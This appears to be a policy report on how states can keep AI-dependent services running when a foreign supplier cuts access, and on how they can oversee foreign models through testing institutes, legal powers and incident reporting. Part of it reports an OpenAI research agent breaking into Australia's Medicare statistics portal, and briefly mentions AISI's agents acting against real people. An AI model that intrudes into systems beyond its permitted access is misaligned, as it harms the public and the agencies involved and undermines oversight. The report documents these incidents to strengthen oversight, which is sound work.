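Arms buyers have longer experience of losing a foreign supplier's support. Iran had received 79 American F-14 fighters by its 1979 revolution. The United States then stopped supplying parts and missiles, and the American technicians left. From September 1980 Iran was also at war with Iraq. Iranian mechanics stripped some aircraft to keep others flying, bought smuggled parts and learned to make simpler ones. Low American estimates from the mid-1980s put the number fit to fly at around 20, but Iranian crews later described a force in much better condition. Some F-14s were still flying four decades after the revolution,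 and in 2008 Congress was still passing laws to keep surplus parts from reaching Iran.

Turkey had been a partner in the F-35 programme since 2002, planned to buy 100 jets, and made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts. In July 2019 it took delivery of a Russian air-defence system, which the US government feared would help Russia learn to detect the F-35. The White House removed Turkey from the programme within a week. Turkey's first jets were at a training base in Arizona and never left the United States. The US Air Force later bought eight aircraft built for Turkey.

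Turkey made parts for the F-35 but still lost its place in the programme, which weakens the case for shared production as protection against being cut off. However, the Pentagon expected to spend more than $500 million on finding other suppliers, and it let Turkish firms keep delivering parts into 2022. Similarly, a country that hosts a supplier's data centres may lose access to the model while its hosting contracts continue.

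The closest precedent for losing access to a hosted model is Ukraine's loss of American intelligence and satellite images in March 2025. After a public argument between the two presidents, the United States paused arms deliveries on 3 March and then stopped sharing intelligence. It also suspended Ukrainian accounts on a government portal for commercial satellite images. Ukraine could still use the weapons it already had, and its ammunition would have lasted for weeks or months, but it lost the intelligence and images as soon as the United States cut access. Washington resumed arms deliveries and intelligence sharing from 11 March. Russian troops recaptured most of the Kursk region's Sudzha district in the same fortnight, though their offensive had started earlier and analysts disagree about how much the pause helped it.

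| System | What the home government withheld | Time until use suffered | What still worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran's F-14s, 1979 | Parts, missiles, technicians | Months, then a decline over years | Part of the fleet, for decades |
| Turkey's F-35s, 2019 | The aircraft | At once | Its older fighters; its parts contracts into 2022 |
| Ukraine, 2025 | Intelligence, satellite images, arms deliveries | Hours for images, weeks or more for ammunition | Weapons already delivered |
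| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 2026 | Permission to serve foreigners | About 90 minutes | Older models from the same company |

### Does the F-35 have a kill switch?

The pause in Ukraine set off a rumour in Europe that the United States could disable an ally's F-35s by remote control. That month the defence ministry of Switzerland, which had ordered 36 of the jets, said that nobody could control or block them from outside and that Switzerland could use them in its own defence without asking permission. The F-35 programme office and the Belgian chief of defence issued similar denials. No public evidence contradicts them, and building a hidden switch would be dangerous because an enemy might find it.

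The Swiss ministry also acknowledged that its jets, like other Western fighters, rely on American satellite navigation and encrypted data links. Critics of the purchase therefore argue that Washington doesn't need a kill switch, because it can withhold parts, software and threat data, and the aircraft will become less useful each month. This seems right, and it is consistent with there being no kill switch. A reasonable guess is that a well-stocked air force would notice missing parts within weeks and outdated threat data within months, but nobody outside the programme can give firm figures.

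The argument is unnecessary for a rented model, because the supplier can stop answering requests. A sealed copy on the state's premises is more like the Swiss jets, because it keeps running but gets no new versions and depends on spare hardware from abroad.

### When the supplier itself refuses

A company can also cut off a government on its own initiative. In August 2025 the Guardian and two Israeli news outlets reported that Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, was keeping recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft, whose terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review, and on 25 September it announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It continued the rest of its work for Israel, including cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that Unit 8200 had moved its data elsewhere before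 the announcement.

Unit 8200 effectively had seven weeks' warning between the first article and Microsoft's announcement. It could also look for another American supplier with different terms, but that would not help if Washington ordered all American suppliers to cut access. A state can reduce the risk of a supplier refusing service by reading the terms of use before it signs. It can also ask for written notice, time to remove its data, and a senior person to appeal to. It should not expect a contract to protect a use that the contract forbids. People outside the state may welcome that limit, since Microsoft's decision provided a check on surveillance that no Israeli regulator had provided.

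Suppliers can also refuse access to testing bodies. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. It can be hard to tell whether the supplier or its government decided to refuse access. OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners in June, reportedly at the US government's request, according to Chatham House.

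### How likely is a long cut-off?

The best reason to think long cut-offs will be rare is that American AI companies need foreign customers. Rozenshtein expected a quick settlement in June partly because a prolonged ban could shake confidence in the whole American AI industry. RUSI expects customers in developing countries to turn to Chinese models if access keeps tightening. Models are also much easier to replace than aircraft. A ministry that lost Fable 5 could send the same requests to Anthropic's older Opus 4.8 within minutes, while Iran could not find another source of F-14s. Some commentators thought the alarm in Europe was overdone for such reasons, and the title of IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* says the order was certainly not "Europe's kill switch".

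The June record supports this for ordinary services but is less reassuring for cyber defence. Fable 5, which earned money from the general public, was back in under three weeks. Mythos 5 had few customers and more dangerous abilities, and ENISA waited until September for access. Defenders are the most likely to want a model that worries its home government, and they bring the supplier little revenue. IAPP's article also criticises the order for sorting people by nationality instead of by threat, since it kept out an allied engineer protecting a hospital but did nothing about an American criminal.

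Revenue will not help if the supplier fails. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the leading AI companies as commercially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn. Someone would probably buy a bankrupt company's models, but the buyer might change the prices or terms, or withdraw old versions.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts (also summarised by the University of Surrey). A guarantee would have given the UK government a commitment to cite in June, though the US government might still have overridden it. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) describes a US administration that now judges allies by how they help the United States win the AI race. A guarantee from such a government is likely to hold only while the ally remains useful to it, so a ministry still needs a fallback that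 works without anyone else's permission.

### Open weights as insurance

For most states, keeping services running means using an open-weight model on their own computers, with some loss of capability. In the joint British and American tests of July 2026, the open-weight model Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing working attacks on one piece of software, compared with 24 per cent for the previous best open-weight model. It was still well behind the closed models in the test on a simulated company network.

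If attempts are independent, a defender can partly make up for a weaker model by using more computing. Suppose a cyber centre uses a model to look for a way into its own network so that it can close it. With Kimi K3's success rate of 10 per cent in that network, the probability that n attempts all fail is 0.9ⁿ, so the centre needs 22 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. At about 65 per cent, the rate of the strongest closed models in July, it needs three. The weaker model therefore needs about seven times as many runs, which may be acceptable. But repetition doesn't help with a task the model can't do at all, such as the most serious kind of attack in ExploitBench, which Kimi K3 never achieved. The 10 per cent figure is also based on ten runs, so the true rate could be quite different.

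Closed models have improved since July, as AISI's Zero Energy results show. The best open-weight models are still Chinese and some months behind, so a state that falls back from GPT-6.2 Astra to one of them today probably loses more cyber capability than the July comparison suggests. But these tests all measure attack, and a model that fails to break into a hardened network may still be good at reading alerts or summarising a log. A ministry can only find out by testing the model on its own work.

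China may stop publishing weights. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing could restrict future models, for instance after someone uses one in an attack on Chinese interests. States could still use the copies they had already downloaded, though these would become outdated. Some governments also distrust Chinese models on principle. A member of the House of Lords who advises the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national AI institute, told ministers in June that Britain should not rely on them "for obvious reasons", and proposed training a British model instead. The worry about hidden backdoors is fair, since no test can rule them out. But it is a stronger objection to giving a Chinese model control of a network for years than to letting it sort alerts for three weeks on computers with no outside connection.

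| Event | Older model, same supplier | Another American supplier | Open weights on the state's own computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order against one company's newest models | Works, as in June 2026 | Works | Works |
| Supplier refuses the customer or fails | Probably lost | Works if its terms allow the use | Works if the licence allows the use |
| US order against all American frontier models | Works only if the order spares it | Works only if the order spares its older models | Works |
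| China stops publishing weights | Works | Works | The existing copy works but ages |
| International network failure | Lost unless hosted locally | Lost unless hosted locally | Works |

The cheapest fallback is an older model from the same supplier, and the June case shows that it can be enough. A ministry should set that up first, then arrange a second supplier. It should pay for its own hardware only for work that has to continue during the rarer events lower in the table.

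### Ranking the work and keeping the copy

Few government tasks need the best model available. Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI (2026), told its parliament in July that frontier access is helpful for "specific use cases" such as advanced research. Officials can sort their uses by how long each could stop before someone was harmed, and whether a weaker model or a person could do the work in the meantime. Asylum summaries can wait because caseworkers can read the transcripts, but alerts from a hospital network need a response even on weekends.

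The state then needs a lawful copy of the weights for the services that can't wait. Some licences exclude certain users or purposes. Meta's licence for its Llama 4 models, for example, grants no rights to companies based in the EU. A lawyer should read the licence before engineers build anything, and the state should store a dated copy with the weights in case the developer changes the terms.

The ministry should keep its copy of the weights on site, too. Kimi K3's weights take up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter. They load in under five minutes from local storage that delivers ten gigabytes a second, while downloading them over a one-gigabit line takes more than six hours and is possible only if the developer still offers them. The archive should also include the software that runs the model, the ministry's instructions and test cases, and the cryptographic fingerprint of the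 weights.

### A worked example

Take a hypothetical national cyber centre that uses a hosted American model to sort security alerts. The inputs are assumptions, and an official can replace them with local figures:

- The centre receives 20,000 alerts a day, of which 6,000 come from hospitals, power and water and need an answer within minutes.
- The model writes about 5,000 tokens per alert, including its working.
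- In the busiest hour, alerts arrive at three times the average rate.
- In the centre's own trial, 32 Nvidia H200 chips running Kimi K3 write 2,000 tokens a second across all requests.

Processing all 20,000 alerts takes 100 million tokens a day, an average of 1,157 tokens a second, rising to 3,472 in the busiest hour. The centre would need two sets of 32 chips to keep up at all times.

The centre can buy half the hardware if it answers urgent alerts at once and leaves the others for quiet hours. The 6,000 urgent alerts require 347 tokens a second on average and 1,042 at the peak, which is just over half of what one set can generate. Over a full day that set can generate 173 million tokens, more than the 100 million that all the alerts require. Its 32 chips have 4.5 terabytes of memory, enough for the model and its work in progress. If one of the four servers fails, the other three can still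 hold the weights, but they will run more slowly.

Staff have to check the alerts that the weaker backup model is unsure about. Suppose a centre receives 20,000 alerts a day, the model marks one in 20 as uncertain, and an analyst needs six minutes to check each of those. Checking all 1,000 would take 100 hours a day, or 13 analysts on eight-hour shifts. A centre that has let its team shrink to five could check only 400, and it would be better to find this out before losing access to the main model.

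The hardware costs about $1.3 million at an assumed $40,000 a chip, servers included. With that cost spread over four years, plus $90,000 a year for electricity and $600,000 a year for four engineers, the fallback costs roughly $1 million a year. If losing the alert service costs the country $1 million a day and a cut-off lasts 19 days, as it did for Fable 5, the fallback pays for itself when the chance of a cut-off in any year is above about 5 per cent.

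That answer depends heavily on the daily loss. If the supplier's older model keeps running and prevents nine-tenths of the damage, the chance has to exceed 50 per cent, and the centre should probably spend its money on analysts and patches. But for the rest of the year the chips can run the centre's tests of each new version, which need computing power anyway.

Planning for a loss of access should include patching, because the AI-run attacks seen so far mostly got in through unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. If a network doesn't have those weaknesses, its defenders have fewer alerts to sort and can manage with a worse model for longer.

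### Rehearsing the switch

The centre should rehearse a cutoff by revoking its own keys to the hosted model on an ordinary working day. Staff should measure how long urgent alerts go unanswered, compare the fallback's decisions with the hosted model's on the same alerts, and record anything else that stops working, as something usually does. For example, the fallback's computers may check staff logins through the same American cloud company, or a contractor's tool that nobody listed may send alerts to the hosted model.

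An hour-long exercise tests only the switch between models. Two full days will show whether the backlog clears at night and whether the analysts can keep up. The exercise should include a weekend, since Lutnick's letter arrived on a Friday evening. The centre needs to repeat it whenever it changes either model, because instructions tuned for one may work badly on the other. It should also practise switching back. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a stricter filter, so a centre that simply reconnected would have been using a system it had never tested.

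## Building a national body able to oversee foreign models

A government needs a fallback to keep a service running after access ends, but it also needs to know when a foreign model has done damage, and for that it mostly relies on the supplier. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI research model got into a restricted statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and reached both public and non-public files. OpenAI informed Services Australia, the agency responsible, on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (EconoTimes, 2026).

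OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. Australia could check only part of this finding. The portal's logs might show which files the model opened, but only OpenAI had records of what the model did with them and where else it had been. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that the breach may have extended to three other government systems. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, described the incident in a speech to the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the late notice.

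Earlier notice might not have been enough, since a warning is of little use unless someone in government is responsible for receiving it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that emails and texts published since then show delays in Canberra too.

No procurement contract would have covered this case, because the agent was not working for Australia. A deploying state therefore needs legal powers, early access to new versions, skilled staff, computing power and prompt incident reports, none of which it can buy along with a model. Britain has the skilled staff and the European Union has the legal powers, but most other states have little of either.

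### Britain's institute works by agreement

AISI has no statutory powers over AI companies, so it cannot order them to hand over a model, report an incident or postpone a release. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) write that its access depends on developers' goodwill. Even so, AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025, according to a minister's answer in Parliament (Hansard). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities before release and with attracting technical talent to government despite paying less than private companies.

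An earlier British government promised to put AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, on a statutory footing. But SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* describes the aim as strengthening the institute's voluntary work with developers, so the promised law might not have compelled anyone to do anything. Britain still has no legislation on frontier AI safety. *Guardrails for growth*, published by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps. Three bear directly on foreign models: Britain has no statutory right of access, no mandatory incident reporting and no power to halt a deployment.

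The committee also points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action "when public and company safety assessments differ". If AISI concludes that a model gives attackers too much help, and the company disagrees and releases it anyway, AISI can publish its findings or brief ministers, who can tell departments not to use the model. Neither AISI nor ministers have a power designed to keep the model off the British market.

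The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for such powers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that it was not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. There is a reasonable case for this, since a company may show a tester a model with its safeguards off because the tester can't fine it. The case is weaker for incidents. A company that has just broken into a government system has an obvious reason to delay telling anyone, and a tester's cooperative approach doesn't remove that reason.

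### The powers of the EU AI Office

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, takes the opposite approach. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them through its AI Office since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the technical documents that developers must keep and any other information it needs to check that they comply with the law. It sets a deadline and can fine a company for false or incomplete answers. If this information is not enough, or if the AI Office is investigating a serious risk across the Union, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code.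 Article 93 then lets the Commission require a developer to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act also requires developers to report to regulators without being asked. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the Act's threshold for the most capable class, which depends mainly on the computing power used in training. It must report serious incidents involving such models without undue delay. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, allows five days for an initial report of a serious cybersecurity breach. Lawyers could dispute whether that covers a research model no customer had used, but a European health agency would at least have had a rule to cite long before day 84.

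It is unclear whether the Commission has yet used Articles 91 to 93 against a frontier developer. Four months would be a short time to complete a case, since the law encourages dialogue with the company before most of these steps. Until there is a case, nobody will know how much access an Article 92 evaluation would give the Commission in practice.

The Act does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, so a defence ministry cannot expect the AI Office to examine a targeting aid on its behalf. The power to withdraw a model from the market also does not help a state that wants a model and cannot get it.

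### Staff, money and the usual position

Most deploying states are more like Australia or Kenya. Australia announced an AI safety institute in November 2025, gave it A$29.9 million and planned to open it in early 2026. Kenya joined the international network of such institutes as a founding member in 2024, but had no testing body close to the size of Britain's. Neither country has powers comparable to the European ones. The table uses figures the governments published, mostly in 2024 and 2025, and some will have changed.

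| Body | Legal power over developers | Money and staff | How it hears of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | None | About £66 million a year; more than 100 technical staff | Companies choose to report |
| EU AI Office | Can demand information, evaluate models, restrict or withdraw them, and impose fines through the Commission | More than 125 staff for all its work; a €9 million tender for outside safety expertise | Developers of the most capable models must report |
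| Canada's institute | None | C$50 million over five years | Companies and partner institutes choose to report |
| Australia's institute | None | A$29.9 million at launch | In the Medicare case, OpenAI informed another agency after 84 days |
| Kenya | None specific to frontier models | No dedicated body of similar size | Partners, suppliers and the press |

The AI Office's headcount overstates its capacity to test models, because its staff also promote AI in industry and write guidance for companies. The office has legal powers but has to hire some of the expertise it needs, while Britain's AISI has the expertise but lacks the powers. Legal powers are probably quicker to add, because it takes years to assemble a hundred people who can test a frontier model.

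Small institutes can still contribute knowledge of local languages. In 2025, members of the international network jointly tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili. Kenyan testers can judge much better than British ones whether a reply in Kiswahili is really a refusal, and an American supplier has little commercial reason to check closely.

### Washington's first look

A foreign tester's access depends on American policy as well as on the company. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the export order against Anthropic. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to devise classified tests of cyber abilities, and a model that scores above a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The developer may then give the government up to 30 days to examine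 the model before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

Participation is formally voluntary under the order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, a law firm's summary, quotes a clause that bars reading the order as creating mandatory licensing. It also describes a provision that matters more to foreigners, under which developers work with the government to choose the trusted partners.

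The details went into a framework that the White House finished in early August and decided not to publish. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it calls for developers to keep the models in high-security environments and log in detail who uses them, and for several officials to take part in each review. Axios could not establish whether any foreign government might count as a trusted partner. It asked the governments most concerned, but the EU declined to comment and Britain did not respond (Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026)).

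The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the scheme is voluntary in name only. It cites GPT-5.6, which OpenAI put on general release only after the administration approved it in July. The think tank is a persistent critic of the president, but the sequence of events supports its argument. A company that had seen Anthropic lose its two newest models would hesitate to decline a voluntary review.

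The Congressional Research Service worries about the opposite problem, that developers might not take part, the threshold might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find much. Both concerns can be right. For a foreign ministry, a voluntary scheme with secret rules may be the worst version, because the ministry can't appeal a refusal or plan around the criteria.

### Can a developer show a new model to an ally first?

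Nothing in the published descriptions of the order forbids a developer from sharing a model with another government before release. If an allied institute counts as a trusted partner, the order puts it behind the American reviewers by up to 30 days, and Washington has a say in whether it gets in at all. If it doesn't count as one, the order leaves its position open. The framework might settle the matter, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, was still listing this among the unknowns on 13 October. (He also wrote the Center for American Progress article.)

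Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) before launching the model on 1 September, although similar American organisations did get access. It was the first time the company had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (2026). On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. The official reason was to secure American systems first, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). A senior official told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

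That is hard to reconcile with AISI's testing of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release only weeks earlier. The American reviewers may have already finished with Astra, or the policy may have been newer than the official implied.

Then on 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had dropped the request, so developers could again give Britain early access (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) carries the Reuters version). Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and AISI has since published results from a pre-release version. The most likely explanation is that the reversal came in time, leaving up to 29 days for the tests. Neither government has confirmed this, and AISI may have had some earlier access.

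METR (2026), a private American research group that measures what AI systems can do, had already recorded its observations on the same model on 23 September, the day before Politico's story. It worked through an API, with some information from Anthropic, under an unpaid agreement. METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR discloses these terms, and a ministry that relies on such a summary should read them before the conclusions. The ministry should also insist on publishing its own findings without edits by the supplier, except to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker.

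A British law would probably not have helped much in September. A statute can make access for testers a condition of selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations, so there were no British sales to block. Europe's legal powers have the same weakness, because they work best against a company that wants to sell in the market but would rather avoid inspection. When the company's home government objects, the deploying state needs a diplomatic agreement that can survive a change of US policy.

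### Does regulation delay models?

Governments hesitate to legislate partly because companies may respond by releasing their models late or not at all. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, tried to measure this in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Relative to the United States, 11 per cent of these releases were delayed or withheld in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. Meta delayed or withheld models most often, affecting about 26 per cent of its releases in the EU and 15 per cent in Britain.

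The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 cases to regulation, mostly data-protection law and especially its rules on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any delays. Britain had fewer delays than the EU, although their data-protection laws are broadly similar. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU enforcing its rules more aggressively and clarifying them more slowly. If so, a government can avoid some delays by explaining its rules early.

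The delays also did less harm than one would expect from the percentages. Britain never had to wait for a model that was then at the top of the ranking GovAI used. The EU had to wait for one, Claude 3 Opus, and only for the web version, which took 71 days. Developers there could use the API on the same day as Americans, so a ministry building its own software would not have had to wait.

GovAI's data ends two months before the Commission could enforce Articles 91 to 93, so it can't show their effect. It does show that delays had become rarer, and in the first five months of 2026 companies delayed or withheld no publicly released model in either market. The American export order came after that, and GovAI itself suggests that US security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. A state that gives up its own powers to keep models arriving on time is guarding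 against a smaller risk than US restrictions.

### Is a second test a waste?

Few people can test a frontier model well, and those who repeat an ally's test are not doing new work. Each extra tester also takes up the developer's engineering time and adds another place from which an unreleased model might leak. On this view, a medium-sized state should accept the results of AISI or the American testers and spend its money elsewhere.

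The numbers give this view some force. GovAI's 375 releases come to about 47 a year. Assume that a thorough general test takes six people four weeks, or 24 person-weeks, and that a tester works 44 weeks a year. Testing everything would then occupy

47 × 24 ÷ 44 ≈ 26 people

in each country. Ten countries doing this separately would need about 256 testers, more than twice AISI's technical staff as of 2025, to produce ten versions of much the same report.

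But relying on one tester is also risky, as Europe's air-safety regulator found with the 737 MAX. If two institutes test independently and each has a 30 per cent chance of missing a given serious fault, the chance that both miss it is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9 per cent.

Institutes are rarely that independent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that safety organisations around the world have adopted AISI's evaluation tools. That makes results easier to compare, but it also means that a blind spot in the tools becomes everyone's blind spot. Say that half of each institute's misses come from shared methods. Fifteen per cent of faults are then invisible to all of them, and each institute misses about 17.6 per cent of the rest on its own. Two institutes together miss

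0.15 + 0.85 × 0.176² ≈ 0.18

or 18 per cent, and a third brings that down only to about 15. So the second test is worth having and the third hardly is, unless the third team does something different. These percentages are invented, but the pattern holds for any sizeable overlap in methods.

Countries could sensibly share the work. If ten did so, with two testing each release, they would need about 51 people in total, or about five each. For each release, the second team should write its own tests and see the first team's results only afterwards.

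Pooled testing already works in favourable conditions. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the full weights by 27 July. The British and American testing bodies published their joint assessment on 23 July, as Woodward and Rogoyski record, so other governments could read it before the weights were due. Neither tester's government controlled access to the model, because it was Chinese. If the model were American, the US government might decide to shut its testing partners out, so a state also needs partners that face the same risk.

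Britain and Canada renewed such a partnership on 13 October. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), they will share information on the risks and abilities of frontier models, and explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend going further, with smaller states pooling their capability in regional groups. Such a group cannot test a closed model that the US government withholds from all its members, but it can negotiate as one customer, and its members can agree that a supplier who shows a new version to one of them may show it to all.

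States cannot delegate some tests, because these require their own documents and people who understand them. American testing for cyber-attack risks, for example, does not show whether a model misreads Kenyan land records or drops negatives from asylum interviews conducted in Tigrinya. Testing for such errors does not duplicate existing work.

### A minimum programme

This section is for a medium-sized state that deploys perhaps six foreign models across its ministries, builds none of its own, and has too small a market to pressure suppliers.

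A government should begin with its own ministries, because it can bind them without foreign consent. Kenya could do this as easily as Germany, through a short law or cabinet rule. The rule can forbid any department to use a model for important work until the department has entered the model in a central register, tested the exact version, kept its own logs and named the person who can stop it. It can also make the contract terms described earlier compulsory, so that any supplier who wants government business has to discuss them.

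The next step is a law requiring companies that sell AI services in the country to appoint a local representative and to report, within a few days of discovery, any incident in which one of their models enters a public system. The duty should cover research models and cases where the agency is not a customer, because the Medicare incident involved both. A fine will worry only a company with revenue or assets the state can reach, but even a modest duty gives a company's lawyers a reason to contact the government.

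The developer's home government may also receive reports before the deploying state does. An American AI task force declared on 9 October that developers must report security incidents with their models. A deploying state should ask the US government and its own allies to pass on any report that concerns its systems.

Someone must be available at all hours to read these reports. Staffing one desk around the clock takes about six people, counting cover for leave and weekends, which is too many for something that may happen three times a year. Most countries already have a cyber centre that is staffed overnight. It is enough to attach two AI specialists to that centre and have them take turns being on call at home.

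A state can manage the testing if it tests only the models it uses. If it uses six models and each changes significantly three times a year, it needs 18 tests a year. If each test uses the government's own documents and takes eight person-weeks, the total is 144 person-weeks, or the work of three to four full-time staff.

| Work | People | Alone or pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Testing ministries' models on their own documents and in local languages | 4 | Alone |
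| Incident specialists in the cyber centre | 2 | Alone, with shared warnings |
| Law, contracts and the register | 3 | Alone, using allies' model clauses |
| A share of general tests on new releases | 5 | Pooled |
| Secure computers and test rooms | 4 | Own site for secret data; an ally's for unreleased models |
| Staff posted to allied institutes | 2 | Pooled |
| Management | 2 | Alone |

These 22 people would cost $4.4 million a year, assuming $200,000 each including overheads. Adding $2 million for computing and use of the models, $1 million for secure premises and $1 million for outside experts brings the total to $8.4 million, about a tenth of what AISI spends. That is realistic for a state like Canada, whose C$50 million over five years is roughly $7 million a year. A state that has already bought chips for a fallback can run many of its tests on them.

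Secure premises are the item most likely to be cut, but they should be kept. Under the unpublished American framework, partners are reportedly expected to have tight security and access logs, so a body without these has little chance of becoming a trusted partner. Secure premises are also hard to get right. The AI Security Institute reported on 1 October that, after its agents acted against real people in July, it needed several of its teams and help from Britain's cyber-defence agency to complete just the first phase of its repairs. A team of four should not attempt dangerous tests with live internet access, and should instead send people to an institute that can contain such tests.

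Only the supplier can monitor training, design the safeguards, contain its research models and repair faults in the weights. A state that tried to duplicate any of this from outside would learn little at great expense. It can still ask for evidence that the supplier has done this work, such as monitoring results and a list of past incidents, and have one person on the testing team read that evidence skeptically.

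Recruiting engineers may be harder than finding the money. AISI shows that good engineers will accept a lower salary for interesting work, but much of the appeal is seeing the newest models first, which a small institute can't promise. Secondments help, because an engineer who spends a year in London or Ottawa testing unreleased models comes home with skills no course teaches. The state should start these postings before it needs the skills, since an ally dealing with its own emergency will have no time to train anyone.
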